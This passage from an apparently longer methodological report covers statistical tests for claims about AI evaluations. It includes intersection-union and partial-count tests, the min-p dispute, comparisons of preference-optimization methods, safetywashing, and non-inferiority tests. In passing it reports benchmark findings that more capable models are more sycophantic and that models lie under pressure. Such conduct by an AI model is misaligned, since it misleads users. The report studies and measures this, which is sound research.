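One objection is that practitioners only need to know which model is best on average. Oh grants that choosing by the mean is often reasonable, especially for an engineer with a deadline, but replies that this does not justify a claim of superiority. His example is someone who picks a model for chemistry tutoring by its overall MMLU score and then finds that it is weak in chemistry. The objection is strongest when the benchmarks and their weights match the intended use, because the mean is then what the user should care about. Even then, "has the highest mean score" would be as informative to that user as "outperforms"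 and would not mislead anyone else.

Another objection is that the cut-offs are arbitrary and too strict. Oh answers that they are lenient by existing standards. Bouthillier and colleagues, in an earlier study of variance in machine-learning benchmarks, recommended a 75% probability of outperforming the rival before claiming superiority, while Oh uses 60%. Lowering the cut-off for the share of benchmarks won to 50% makes little difference, and between 35% and 75% of pairs still fail at least one check. On HELM MMLU, the failure rate stays above 30% when any one of the three cut-offs changes. But Oh also writes that the rates on all ten leaderboards remain above 50% even with the most lenient cut-offs. His own results contradict this, because four of the ten rates are already below 50% with the default cut-offs.

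Counting a pair as fragile when it fails any of three checks also raises the total. On VBench, 54% of pairs fail at least one check, but no more than 47% fail any particular one. The exact percentages therefore depend on choices that other researchers could reasonably make differently. The general finding seems secure, because many leads depend on a few tasks even in the most lenient versions.

A model may fail a check by winning on few tasks, either because its lead is due to luck or because the benchmark combines abilities that conflict. Oh concedes that his checks cannot distinguish these causes. He offers them as descriptions to report beside the mean and does not want conferences to reject papers that fail them.

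### Testing a claim about every benchmark

The checks so far don't account for chance variation in the scores. If two methods were equally good and ties were impossible, each benchmark would be like a coin toss. The new method would lead on at least five of eight benchmarks 36% of the time, so a bare majority of wins is weak evidence that it is better. It would lead on all eight only about 0.4% of the time.

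A higher score on every benchmark is good evidence that two methods differ on at least one benchmark, but much weaker evidence that the new method is better on all of them. A method that is far better than its rival on seven benchmarks and exactly equal on the eighth will still lead on all eight about half the time.

The intersection-union test deals with this problem. Its null hypothesis, the statement that the data have to rule out, is that the new method fails to be better on at least one benchmark:

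$$H_0: \Delta(d) \le 0 \text{ for at least one } d \qquad H_1: \Delta(d) > 0 \text{ for every } d$$

Here $\Delta(d)$ is the true difference, not the reported one. The researcher tests each benchmark separately and claims superiority on every benchmark only if every p-value is at or below the cut-off $\alpha$, usually 0.05. This is the same as requiring the largest p-value to be at or below $\alpha$.

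The test needs no correction for the number of comparisons. Suppose the claim is false, so that there is some benchmark $d^*$ on which the new method is not truly better. To make the false claim, the researcher would need a significant result on $d^*$, along with all the others. Hence

$$P(\text{false claim}) \le P(p_{d^*} \le \alpha) \le \alpha$$

This holds whether or not the benchmarks are independent. The Bonferroni correction is for authors who announce each significant benchmark as a separate win. Every extra test gives them another chance of a false win, whereas the intersection-union test requires them to pass every test. A claim that NSPO beats every rival on every benchmark, for example, would need all 112 p-values to be at or below 0.05, but none would have to meet the much stricter Bonferroni cut-off.

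The invented paper at the start of this report does not show that its method is better on all five benchmarks. Its smallest lead is 1.2 points, in mathematics, and if the two scores are treated as independent, the one-sided p-value for that lead is about 0.34.

The test is demanding even for a method that deserves to pass. Suppose that a method is truly better on ten independent benchmarks, and that each test has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The chance that all ten succeed is

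$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

The authors would therefore fail to establish a true claim about 89% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing all ten tests, they would need about 98% power on each, which takes roughly twice as many items per benchmark. Researchers may be able to add items to some benchmarks, but many have a fixed and fairly small set. With the original number of items, the chance of passing all ten is higher than 11% if results on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, but it cannot exceed 80%, the power of a single test.

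A failed test is therefore poor evidence that a method is worse somewhere. Requiring this test of every paper that compares methods would also be unreasonable. Only papers that claim a method is better on every benchmark need it, and they can avoid it by making a smaller claim.

### Claiming a win on at least some benchmarks

A claim that a method is better on most benchmarks, rather than all of them, still requires a valid count of wins. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) criticizes two common ways of counting. The first counts the datasets on which the method has the higher score, which ignores chance. The second counts the datasets on which the difference is significant at the 0.05 level, but doesn't correct for multiple comparisons. If there are no real differences, the second method has a 0.40 probability of producing at least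 one false win across ten independent datasets, and a 0.994 probability across 100.

Dror and colleagues recommend a test, developed by the statisticians Benjamini and Heller, of whether the new method is truly better on at least $u$ of the $k$ benchmarks, for a $u$ the researcher chooses. Setting $u = k$ tests the claim that the method is better on every benchmark. Setting $u = 1$ tests only whether it is better on at least one, which would be no evidence of consistency.

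One version of the method works as follows. Put the p-values in order from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(k)}$, and calculate

$$p^{u/k} = (k - u + 1)\, p_{(u)}$$

Even if the $u-1$ smallest p-values all belong to real wins, the total is still one short of $u$. The researcher therefore sets them aside and tests whether at least one of the remaining $k-u+1$ benchmarks is a real win, with a Bonferroni correction for that number. Starting from $u = 1$, the researcher increases $u$ until the corrected p-value exceeds 0.05. The last $u$ that passes is a lower bound on the number of real wins, with 95% confidence. When $u = k$, the multiplier is 1 and the formula gives the largest p-value, so the intersection-union test is a special case.

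Suppose ten benchmarks give p-values of 0.001, 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004, 0.006, 0.008, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.4. Simple counting gives eight significant wins. For $u = 7$ the formula gives $4 \times 0.008 = 0.032$, which passes, but for $u = 8$ it gives $3 \times 0.03 = 0.09$, which fails. The results therefore support the claim that the method is better on at least seven of the ten benchmarks. They don't support a claim about every benchmark, because one p-value is 0.4. Readers lose little from the change in wording, and they learn that there may be up to three exceptions.

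This version is valid no matter how the benchmarks depend on one another. Dror and colleagues also describe a version based on Fisher's method of combining p-values, which often detects more wins but assumes the datasets are independent. Alignment papers usually test the same trained model on several related safety benchmarks, so the version that doesn't assume independence is safer for them.

### The min-p dispute

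*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), a disputed ICLR 2025 paper, shows how a test of the average can end up supporting a claim about every setting. It proposed min-p, a rule for choosing each next word as a language model writes. This is text generation rather than alignment, but the statistical question is the same. The paper had the 18th-highest review scores of all submissions, and the conference selected it for an oral presentation.

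A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Basic sampling draws from all of them. Top-p, an established alternative, keeps only the most likely words, adding them in order until their probabilities reach a total of $p$. Min-p keeps every word whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely word's. Suppose the five most likely words have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p with a setting of 0.9 keeps the first three. Min-p with a setting of 0.1 keeps only the first, because the cut-off is a tenth of 80%, or 8%. Raising another setting, the temperature, evens out the probabilities, which makes the text more varied and, past some point, incoherent. Min-p is meant to keep the text coherent while preserving that variety.

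In one of the paper's experiments, 54 people rated stories for quality and diversity from 1 to 10. The stories were generated at three temperatures, with a "low diversity" and a "high diversity" setting for each sampling rule. The original paper stated that min-p "consistently scored higher than top-p sampling across all settings" and supported this with one paired t-test, significant at the 0.05 level.

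Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-analysed the public ratings. They found that a third of the scores were for basic sampling, a baseline the reviewed paper had left out. They then compared min-p with both baselines in the high-diversity setting, where it was supposed to have an advantage. The table shows leads calculated from the mean ratings in the current version of *Turning Up the Heat*, with Schaeffer et al.'s one-sided p-values in brackets.

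| Temperature | Rating | Lead over top-p, low diversity | Lead over top-p, high diversity | Lead over basic, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quality | 1.10 | 0.35 (.023) | 0.06 (.370) |
| 1 | Diversity | 3.43 | 0.70 (.006) | 0.08 (.378) |
| 2 | Quality | 2.19 | 0.23 (.121) | 0.13 (.260) |
| 2 | Diversity | 5.08 | 0.30 (.078) | 0.39 (.034) |
| 3 | Quality | 1.99 | 0.46 (.025) | 0.74 (.001) |
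| 3 | Diversity | 5.35 | 0.17 (.195) | 0.23 (.201) |

Five of the twelve comparisons are significant at the 0.05 level, and one remains so after a Bonferroni correction. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the right test for "consistently" is the intersection-union test, which requires all twelve to be significant. Min-p fails it because the largest p-value is .378. The partial count gives p-values of $12 \times 0.001 = 0.012$ for at least one real win and $11 \times 0.006 = 0.066$ for at least two. At the 0.05 level, the high-diversity ratings therefore support a win in at least one of the twelve comparisons.

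The evidence still doesn't support the original sentence when basic sampling is left out and the comparison is only with top-p, the one method the sentence mentioned. Only three of the six high-diversity comparisons with top-p are significant, and the largest p-value is .195.

Min-p had a higher mean rating than top-p in all twelve combinations of temperature, rating and diversity setting, so "across all settings" correctly described these ratings. But the paper supported the claim with a single t-test on the pooled ratings from every setting, and that test shows only that min-p scored higher on average.

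The average also depended heavily on the low-diversity half of the experiment, which accounted for about 90% of min-p's total lead over top-p. There, top-p was set to 0.1, so it kept only the most likely word whenever that word's probability was at least 10%. The three stories that people rated together were therefore probably very similar, and their diversity ratings were between 1.8 and 2.4 out of 10. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this setting poorly chosen, and report that the min-p researchers had publicly called the low-diversity settings "quite experimental". As in the invented jailbreak table, a few very large leads produce a result that readers then apply to all the other comparisons.

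The paper also left basic sampling out of its table. In the low-diversity setting, min-p had lower ratings than basic sampling for both quality and diversity at temperatures 1 and 2. Including basic sampling would have given the table four exceptions to a claim that min-p won in all settings.

The authors replied mainly by changing their paper. According to Schaeffer (2025), in a blog post also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, they publicly confirmed that they had pooled the data, revised the paper after the review process had ended, and posted a comment acknowledging some of the changes. He considers that comment misleading and incomplete. The current version restores the ratings for basic sampling and thanks Schaeffer and Kazdan for constructive discussions. The section on human ratings no longer includes the phrase "across all settings", but the conclusion still says that min-p "consistently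 outperforms existing methods in both quality and diversity".

Nguyen and colleagues also defend min-p with a second experiment. They argue that the first one understated its advantage because the software applied the temperature after discarding unlikely words instead of before, and because raters overlooked incoherent text. They corrected the software, replaced the short samples with complete stories and gave top-p more usual settings of 0.9 and 0.95. At temperature 3, min-p at 0.1 then scored 5.80 for quality, compared with 1.23 for top-p at 0.9. At temperature 1, the differences were much smaller. With the higher-diversity settings, min-p scored 7.33 for quality and both baselines scored 7.20, a gap well within the standard errors.

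Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p has large advantages only at settings where its ratings are worse than it could get at others. For diversity, this depends on a disputed number. The min-p paper gives min-p a diversity rating of 7.80 at temperature 2, the highest in the experiment. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate 5.80 from the public data, which would be below the ratings at temperature 1. The current version of the paper still has 7.80.

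According to a table caption in the current paper, min-p achieves "superior performance across benchmarks and temperatures". The table compares min-p with top-p at five temperatures on each of two benchmarks. Min-p scores higher in eight of the ten comparisons, ties in one where both score zero, and scores lower in one (35.18 against 36.09, on GSM8K at temperature 0.7). That gap is within the reported error, so it does not show that top-p is better there, but the caption is false if it means that min-p scores higher in every comparison.

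The two sides also disagree about what to compare. Nguyen and colleagues compared the rules at fixed temperatures, since users often choose a temperature first. On GPQA, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 26.34 with min-p and 6.47 with top-p at temperature 2, but about 29 with both at 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues compared each rule at its best temperature and setting on GSM8K, with equal amounts of tuning, and found little difference for most of the 18 models they tried. Both results can be right, because the first is about performance at a given temperature and the second is about the best performance each rule can reach. There is fairly good evidence that min-p loses less than top-p at high temperatures. Schaeffer and colleagues accept a weak form of this claim, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that quality at high temperatures can be lower than at the best low temperatures.

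## Better than which methods, on which models

A statistical test can only compare the scores in a table. If the baselines in the table are weak, a new method can beat them on every benchmark, with every p-value far below 0.05, and still be no better than what developers already use. In the claim "outperforms existing methods", the comparison class $B$ is all published alternatives, each with the settings a competent user would choose. The tested set $B_0$ is smaller and can include badly tuned versions of good methods, a problem that also came up in the min-p dispute. A ranking found on one small model may also fail to hold on a larger one.

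Preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, provides good evidence on both points. Researchers have published dozens of such methods, often claiming that theirs beat the others, and two recent studies compared large groups of them under the same conditions.

### DPO and SimPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the standard method of this kind. For a prompt $x$, let $y_w$ be the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one. Let $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ be the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ the probability that a frozen copy from before training assigns to it. DPO adjusts the weights to reduce the average over all pairs of

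$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_w) - r(y_l)]\big), \qquad r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $r(y)$ measures how far an answer's log probability has risen since training began. The loss falls when the better answer gains more probability, relative to the frozen copy, than the worse answer does. The researcher chooses $\beta$, which controls how far the model moves from the copy.

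Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed a version without the frozen copy, which saves memory and computing time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[q(y_w) - q(y_l)] - \gamma\big), \qquad q(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y|x)}{|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. Dividing by $|y|$ makes $q(y)$ the average log probability per token, so longer answers are not at a disadvantage. The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the better answer should lead.

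Meng and colleagues claim in their abstract that SimPO "consistently and significantly outperforms existing approaches". They compared it with eight other preference methods in four set-ups, using models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and three chat benchmarks judged by another language model. On AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for answer length, SimPO scored 3.6 to 4.8 points higher than the next-best method in every set-up. On Arena-Hard, CPO scored higher than SimPO in one set-up, by 22.6 to 21.0, which Meng and colleagues acknowledge and attribute to CPO's longer answers. On MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge, at least one other method scored slightly higher than SimPO in each set-up, though they consider that benchmark too small to separate the methods. The evidence is good for one chat benchmark, mixed for the other two, and limited to models of similar size.

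### Twenty versions under the same conditions

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with 20 versions of DPO, including plain DPO, using the same code and data and changing only the loss. The training pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K school-mathematics problems, and each version ran with five seeds. The 19 comparisons with plain DPO used a Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0026. No version scored significantly higher than plain DPO, which averaged 49.8% on GSM8K, and only SimPO scored significantly lower, averaging 38.2%.

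Li concludes that changes to the loss "yield negligible gains", but the results don't support a claim that strong. Eleven of the 19 alternatives scored higher than plain DPO, and the best, ORPO, led by 4.1 points (p = 0.013). Li puts the study's power at 80% for a difference of 1 point, or 0.8 standard deviations, but ORPO's lead was 2.5 standard deviations and still missed the significance cut-off. With five seeds and a typical variation of 2 points between them, an alternative would need a true lead of roughly 7 points to have an 80% chance of meeting that cut-off. The study rules out very large gains over DPO, but it could easily have missed gains of 3 or 4 points.

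Li also trained a smaller group of methods at several model sizes. The table gives accuracy in percent. Strict scoring counts an answer only if it is in the required format, while flexible scoring extracts the number from any format. SFT trains a model to imitate correct solutions, IPO and KTO are related to DPO, and SGRPO is a form of reinforcement learning.

| Method | GSM8K, 1.5B, strict | GSM8K, 3B, strict | GSM8K, 7B, strict | GSM8K, 7B, flexible | MATH, 1.5B |
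|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 58.0 | – | – | – | 26.6 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 | 27.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 | – |
| KTO | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 26.6 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 26.5 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 | 26.7 |

SimPO ranks last at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but first at 7 billion, where the ranking is almost the reverse of that at 1.5 billion. Researchers would have advised against SimPO if they had tested only the smaller models, and might have recommended it if they had tested only the largest.

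SimPO's first place is uncertain, however. It leads DPO by 2.0 points on 1,319 questions, with a standard error of about 1.4 points on the difference if the two scores are independent. Under flexible scoring, DPO comes first and SimPO fourth of five. It is safer to conclude that SimPO went from about 10 points behind DPO to close to it.

Differences between methods also depend on the task. Among the five methods that Li tested on both benchmarks at 1.5 billion parameters, the gap between best and worst was 19.3 points on GSM8K, the task the models were trained for, and 0.54 points on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. A single MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the ranking of the methods on MATH means very little.

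Li tested only one family of models and trained them only on mathematics. Most results at 3 billion parameters come from a single run. At 7 billion, Li used LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by training only a small set of added weights. LoRA made little difference at 3 billion, which suggests that model size, rather than LoRA, caused the change in ranking, but Li did not do a full training run at 7 billion to confirm this.

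The study's code also had a bug. It did not pass the seed to the component that orders the training data, so runs with different seeds could produce identical models. In the main experiment, 12 of the 20 versions had exactly the same final loss for all five seeds, which makes the reported variation hard to interpret. After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each, and their ranking did not change. In these runs, IPO's worst score (52.0) was above DPO's best (49.6), which is another reason to doubt the claim that no alternative improves on DPO.

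### Equal tuning budgets

SimPO's poor result may be due in large part to its settings. Li describes the settings as each method's published defaults, but ran SimPO with $\beta = 0.1$, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5. A pair meets SimPO's margin only when the average log probability per token of the better answer exceeds that of the worse one by $\gamma/\beta$. With Li's values, this is $0.5/0.1 = 5$, so the geometric mean probability of the better answer's tokens would have to be $e^5$, or about 148, times that of the worse one's. With the settings that Meng and colleagues chose for their four set-ups, the factor is between 1.1 and 2.2. But Li used the same settings at 7 billion parameters, where SimPO did well, so the settings can't be the whole explanation.

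In a fair comparison, authors tune every method equally. They try a similar number of settings for each method, over ranges that suit it, and use the same data to choose among them. Otherwise, a rival with bad settings looks worse than it is. Trying more settings also inflates a method's score by chance if authors report the same scores they used to choose the settings. For example, if all of a method's settings are equally good and each measured score has random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 3 scores will be about 0.8 points too high on average, and the best of 12 about 1.6 points too high.

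Meng and colleagues tried 12 combinations of SimPO's two method-specific settings, 3 values of DPO's one, and 16 combinations for a method called SLiC-HF. For each method, they also tried four learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights. The searches were unequal, but equal counts would not have been obviously fairer, because SimPO has more settings to tune than DPO. Under the assumption above, the extra luck from trying more combinations would be worth less than a point, too little to account for SimPO's leads on AlpacaEval 2. They also warn that earlier work may have reported weak baselines for lack of tuning.

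A new method can appear better only because the baseline was poorly tuned. Several papers claimed that their new optimizers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights, trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice for language models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied recipe could make it up to twice as fast on a small model, a gain as large as most of the claimed improvements. With all eleven optimizers carefully tuned, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

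Giving every optimizer the same settings would also have been unfair. Lion worked best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) of about 0.6, while AdamW worked best with about 0.1. Even careful tuning did not settle the ranking. Wen and colleagues found that optimizers using whole matrices of weights performed best, while a concurrent study by Semenov and colleagues favoured others. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the amount of data per training step. This work concerns the first stage of training, not alignment, but comparisons in alignment have the same problem with under-tuned rivals.

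Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight preference methods the same way, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, originally had no $\beta$. On an 8-billion-parameter model, adding and tuning one raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3. The smaller gain is about as large as SimPO's original lead over its best rival.

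Gorbatovski and colleagues write that, after tuning, all methods perform "similarly or worse than DPO". Here "similarly" includes some small leads over DPO. On the 8-billion-parameter model, ORPO did best overall, and SimPO scored 21.5 on Arena-Hard to DPO's 19.0, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. On a summarization task with a 3-billion-parameter model, a judge preferred SimPO's summaries to the reference ones 91.6% of the time and DPO's 91.2%. A well-tuned SimPO can therefore match DPO on a small model, at least on an easy task.

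The most important design choice was whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise. Pairwise losses, including those of DPO and SimPO, depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Pointwise losses push the better answer's score up and the worse one's down separately. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the four pairwise methods scored 19.0 to 21.5 on Arena-Hard and the four pointwise ones scored 13.5 to 17.3. If the distinction were irrelevant, the pairwise methods would take the top four places one time in 70 (p = 0.014), because there are 70 ways to pick four methods out of eight. At 3 billion parameters, the results were mixed.

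Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of a model's capacity to shift the scores of all answers to a prompt together, which doesn't improve their order. This should matter most on tasks of intermediate difficulty for the model, and their results fit that pattern. The results also fit the small differences Li found at 1.5 billion parameters, but they count against Li's broader view that the loss function hardly matters, because one property of the loss did matter on the larger models.

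### Copied scores, re-run baselines and prompts

Authors can copy a competing method's score from the paper that introduced it, or run the method again themselves. A copied score comes from people who wanted the method to succeed and tuned it accordingly, but the test conditions were usually different. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) compared the set-ups of SafeLoRA and SaLoRA, two well-known methods for keeping a model safe while adapting it to a new task. The original papers differed in which layers they trained, the learning rate, the length of training, the harmful questions and the model that judged the answers. If an author copied both scores into one table, the gap between them would reflect these differences as well as the methods.

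Training length and evaluation choices could change the result of a comparison between methods. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues adapted four models to ordinary tasks, harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the training data and then less common again. A competing method therefore looks less safe if its training is stopped early. The study's conclusions also changed with the set of harmful questions and with the judge used to assess the answers.

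Rerunning the baseline removes these differences, but the people running it then have a competing method of their own. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning and found that most reported much lower scores for the starting model than its developers or independent testers had obtained. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the correctly tested starting model. Likely causes of the low starting scores included badly formatted prompts, software that failed to find the answer in the model's text, unsuitable sampling settings and limits on answer length.

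Chandak and colleagues concede that some of their comparisons are not fully fair, because the official scores came from prompts with worked examples, while some of the papers used none. But they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat simply adding examples to the prompt. The same point applies when authors compare whole models but write careful instructions for their own and give the others a generic prompt.

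In Li's results, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% on GSM8K under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring before any further training. A method that taught this model only the answer format could raise its strict score by more than 50 points. Authors who rerun a baseline can catch many such errors by comparing its score with the published one and explaining any large gap.

The choice of model can have a similar effect. One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, trained a Qwen model with random rewards and reported a gain of 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 28.8 points for correct rewards. Random rewards often failed on Llama and OLMo models, so a study of Qwen alone would have suggested a false general rule. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute such conflicting conclusions to how well a model already suits the task. Li's study used only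 Qwen models.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A method can beat strong, well-tuned alternatives on every safety benchmark without doing anything specific to safety. If the benchmark scores depend on knowledge and reasoning, anything that makes the model more capable will raise them. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety, and measures how easily this could happen.

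They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general-ability benchmarks and put the benchmarks on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and each model's score on it served as its capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

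| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding biased guesses | −0.37 |
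| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking actions in games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, the general-ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By this measure, ETHICS and TruthfulQA resembled general-ability tests, but more capable models were more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues cautiously suggest that scores on tests of what a model knows rise with its general ability, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave may not.

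Later work mostly supports that distinction. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates accuracy from honesty, meaning whether a model says what it believes under pressure to lie. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous actions, describes general capability as "largely decoupled" from that tendency.

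In the newest results, the link between safety scores and general capability also depends on the scoring rule and the sample of models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Its official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Across 20 models, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on the knowledge test MMLU. Specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly passes, had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU on the same models, compared with 0.85 on the first nine.

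With only seven models, the researchers also saw an apparent conflict between R-Judge specificity and safety on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 across those seven models but 0.02 across 18. About a quarter of random sets of seven drawn from the 18 gave a correlation, positive or negative, of at least 0.5 in size.

Wang and colleagues also tested a baseline program that calls every record unsafe. About 52.7% of R-Judge's records are unsafe, so the program catches all of them and 52.7% of its alarms are correct. Its F1 is $2 \times 0.527/(1 + 0.527) = 0.69$, higher than that of five of the 21 real models. Authors who compared a new method only with those five could report an improvement even if their method simply called every record unsafe.

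Low ability can also distort a safety score. AgentHarm's main score measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails looks safer than one that succeeds. Low ability can make a model look less safe, too. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions, some began to answer harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

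These correlations compare whole models that differ in many ways, so none of them shows that a particular method's gains came from general ability. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, for example, stronger alignment raised the TruthfulQA score while the mathematics score fell by almost 17 points, so better general ability is unlikely to explain the gain. The worry is most serious when a method raises both kinds of score, or adds general training data that the methods it is compared with did not use.

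### Robustness to unseen attacks

Benchmarks and models at least have names, but no one can list the attacks covered by a claim such as "robust to unseen attacks". Let $A$ be the set of all possible attacks and $f(a)$ the share of attempts that succeed with attack $a$. On its strongest reading, the claim is that even the best attack rarely works, so that $\max_{a \in A} f(a)$ is close to zero. Authors can only test a smaller set $A_0$, and

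$$\max_{a \in A_0} f(a) \le \max_{a \in A} f(a)$$

The worst tested result is therefore a lower limit on the true worst case, apart from measurement error. Trying another attack can raise this limit but never reduce it.

Testing a defence on more prompts of the same kind does not show that it stops other kinds. If none of 200 jailbreak prompts succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 1.5%, but only for prompts of the kind sampled. Some authors leave one type of attack out of training and then test on it. A good result supports the claim that the defence stopped a type it was not trained on, and repeating the test with each type left out in turn strengthens the evidence. However, researchers already knew about all of these types.

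Generalizing to untested cases is usually reasonable when those cases aren't chosen with the claim in mind. But attackers look for exceptions, so a defence can fail in practice even if it stops almost every attack a researcher would think to try. Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that most of 12 defences with near-zero published failure rates failed under stronger tests.

Authors can make a robustness claim testable by naming a set of attacks that someone could search or reason about. For example, "any change of up to ten characters to these prompts" describes a finite set, and a proof might cover all of it. A result such as "no success in 500 hours of attempts by ten experienced testers" doesn't rule out that another tester would succeed, but it shows readers how much effort went into the attempts.

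## What it takes to show that no other ability was lost

Authors usually support a no-loss claim with an argument like this:

1. We tested the model on several general benchmarks before and after training.
2. No score fell significantly, and the average hardly moved.
3. So the training did not harm the model's general ability.

Stable benchmark scores do not show that a model kept all its other abilities. A test can miss a real drop, and gains on one benchmark can cancel losses on another in an average. A model can also keep its score while getting different questions right, or lose an ability that none of the benchmarks measure.

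### When a drop is not significant

Suppose a model scores about 80% on HumanEval both before and after safety training. With 164 problems, each score has a standard error of 3.1 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{164}} = 0.044$$

or 4.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends almost 9 points to either side of the observed difference. On GSM8K, with 1,319 problems, it extends about 3 points. Two identical HumanEval scores are therefore compatible with a true loss of 8 points. If training had really cost the model 5 points, the authors would find a significant drop only about one time in five.

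In the invented paper, the 2.6-point drop in mathematics is not significant, but the interval for the change runs from −8.1 to +2.9 points. A smaller benchmark is more likely to show no significant drop, so accepting that result as evidence that no ability was lost gives researchers an incentive to test less.

A non-inferiority test removes that reward, because the data have to rule out a large loss. With $\Delta$ as the true change in the score and the margin $\delta$ as the largest loss that still counts as negligible, the hypotheses are

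$$H_0: \Delta \le -\delta \qquad H_1: \Delta > -\delta$$

To test for non-inferiority, authors choose $\delta$ before testing, calculate the confidence interval for the change, and claim no meaningful loss only if the whole interval lies above $-\delta$. An equivalence test also limits gains, so the whole interval has to lie between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. A no-loss claim needs only non-inferiority, because it allows for improvement. Krishnamachari recommends a 95% interval for both tests. Many papers use a 90% interval, which limits the chance of a false claim to 5%.

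The table shows four possible results with a margin of 2 points.

| Interval for the change | Significant drop? | Rules out a 2-point loss? |
|---|---|---|
| −8.7 to +8.7 | No | No |
| −1.5 to +1.5 | No | Yes |
| −1.4 to −0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| −5.0 to −1.0 | Yes | No |

An author who looks only for statistically significant drops would report the top two results in the same way, although the top one provides almost no information. They would also have to report the interval from −1.4 to −0.2 as a failure, although it shows that the loss is small.

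A statistically significant effect can still be negligible. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how safety scores change when software lets a model work in several steps or divides the work among several agents. One such set-up, ReAct, had a statistically significant effect overall, but the effect was equivalent to zero within the paper's margin of 2 points. Only four of the 12 comparisons on individual benchmarks met that margin. On BBQ, a test of biased answers, the interval for ReAct's effect ran from −0.7 to +0.3 points, while the multi-agent set-up lowered the score by 7.6 points.

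### How many items a no-loss claim needs

Both versions of a model usually answer the same questions, so authors can use a paired comparison. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that only the items on which the two versions score differently carry information about which is better. If $f$ is the share of such items and the two versions are equally accurate, the standard error of the difference is

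$$SE = \sqrt{f/n}$$

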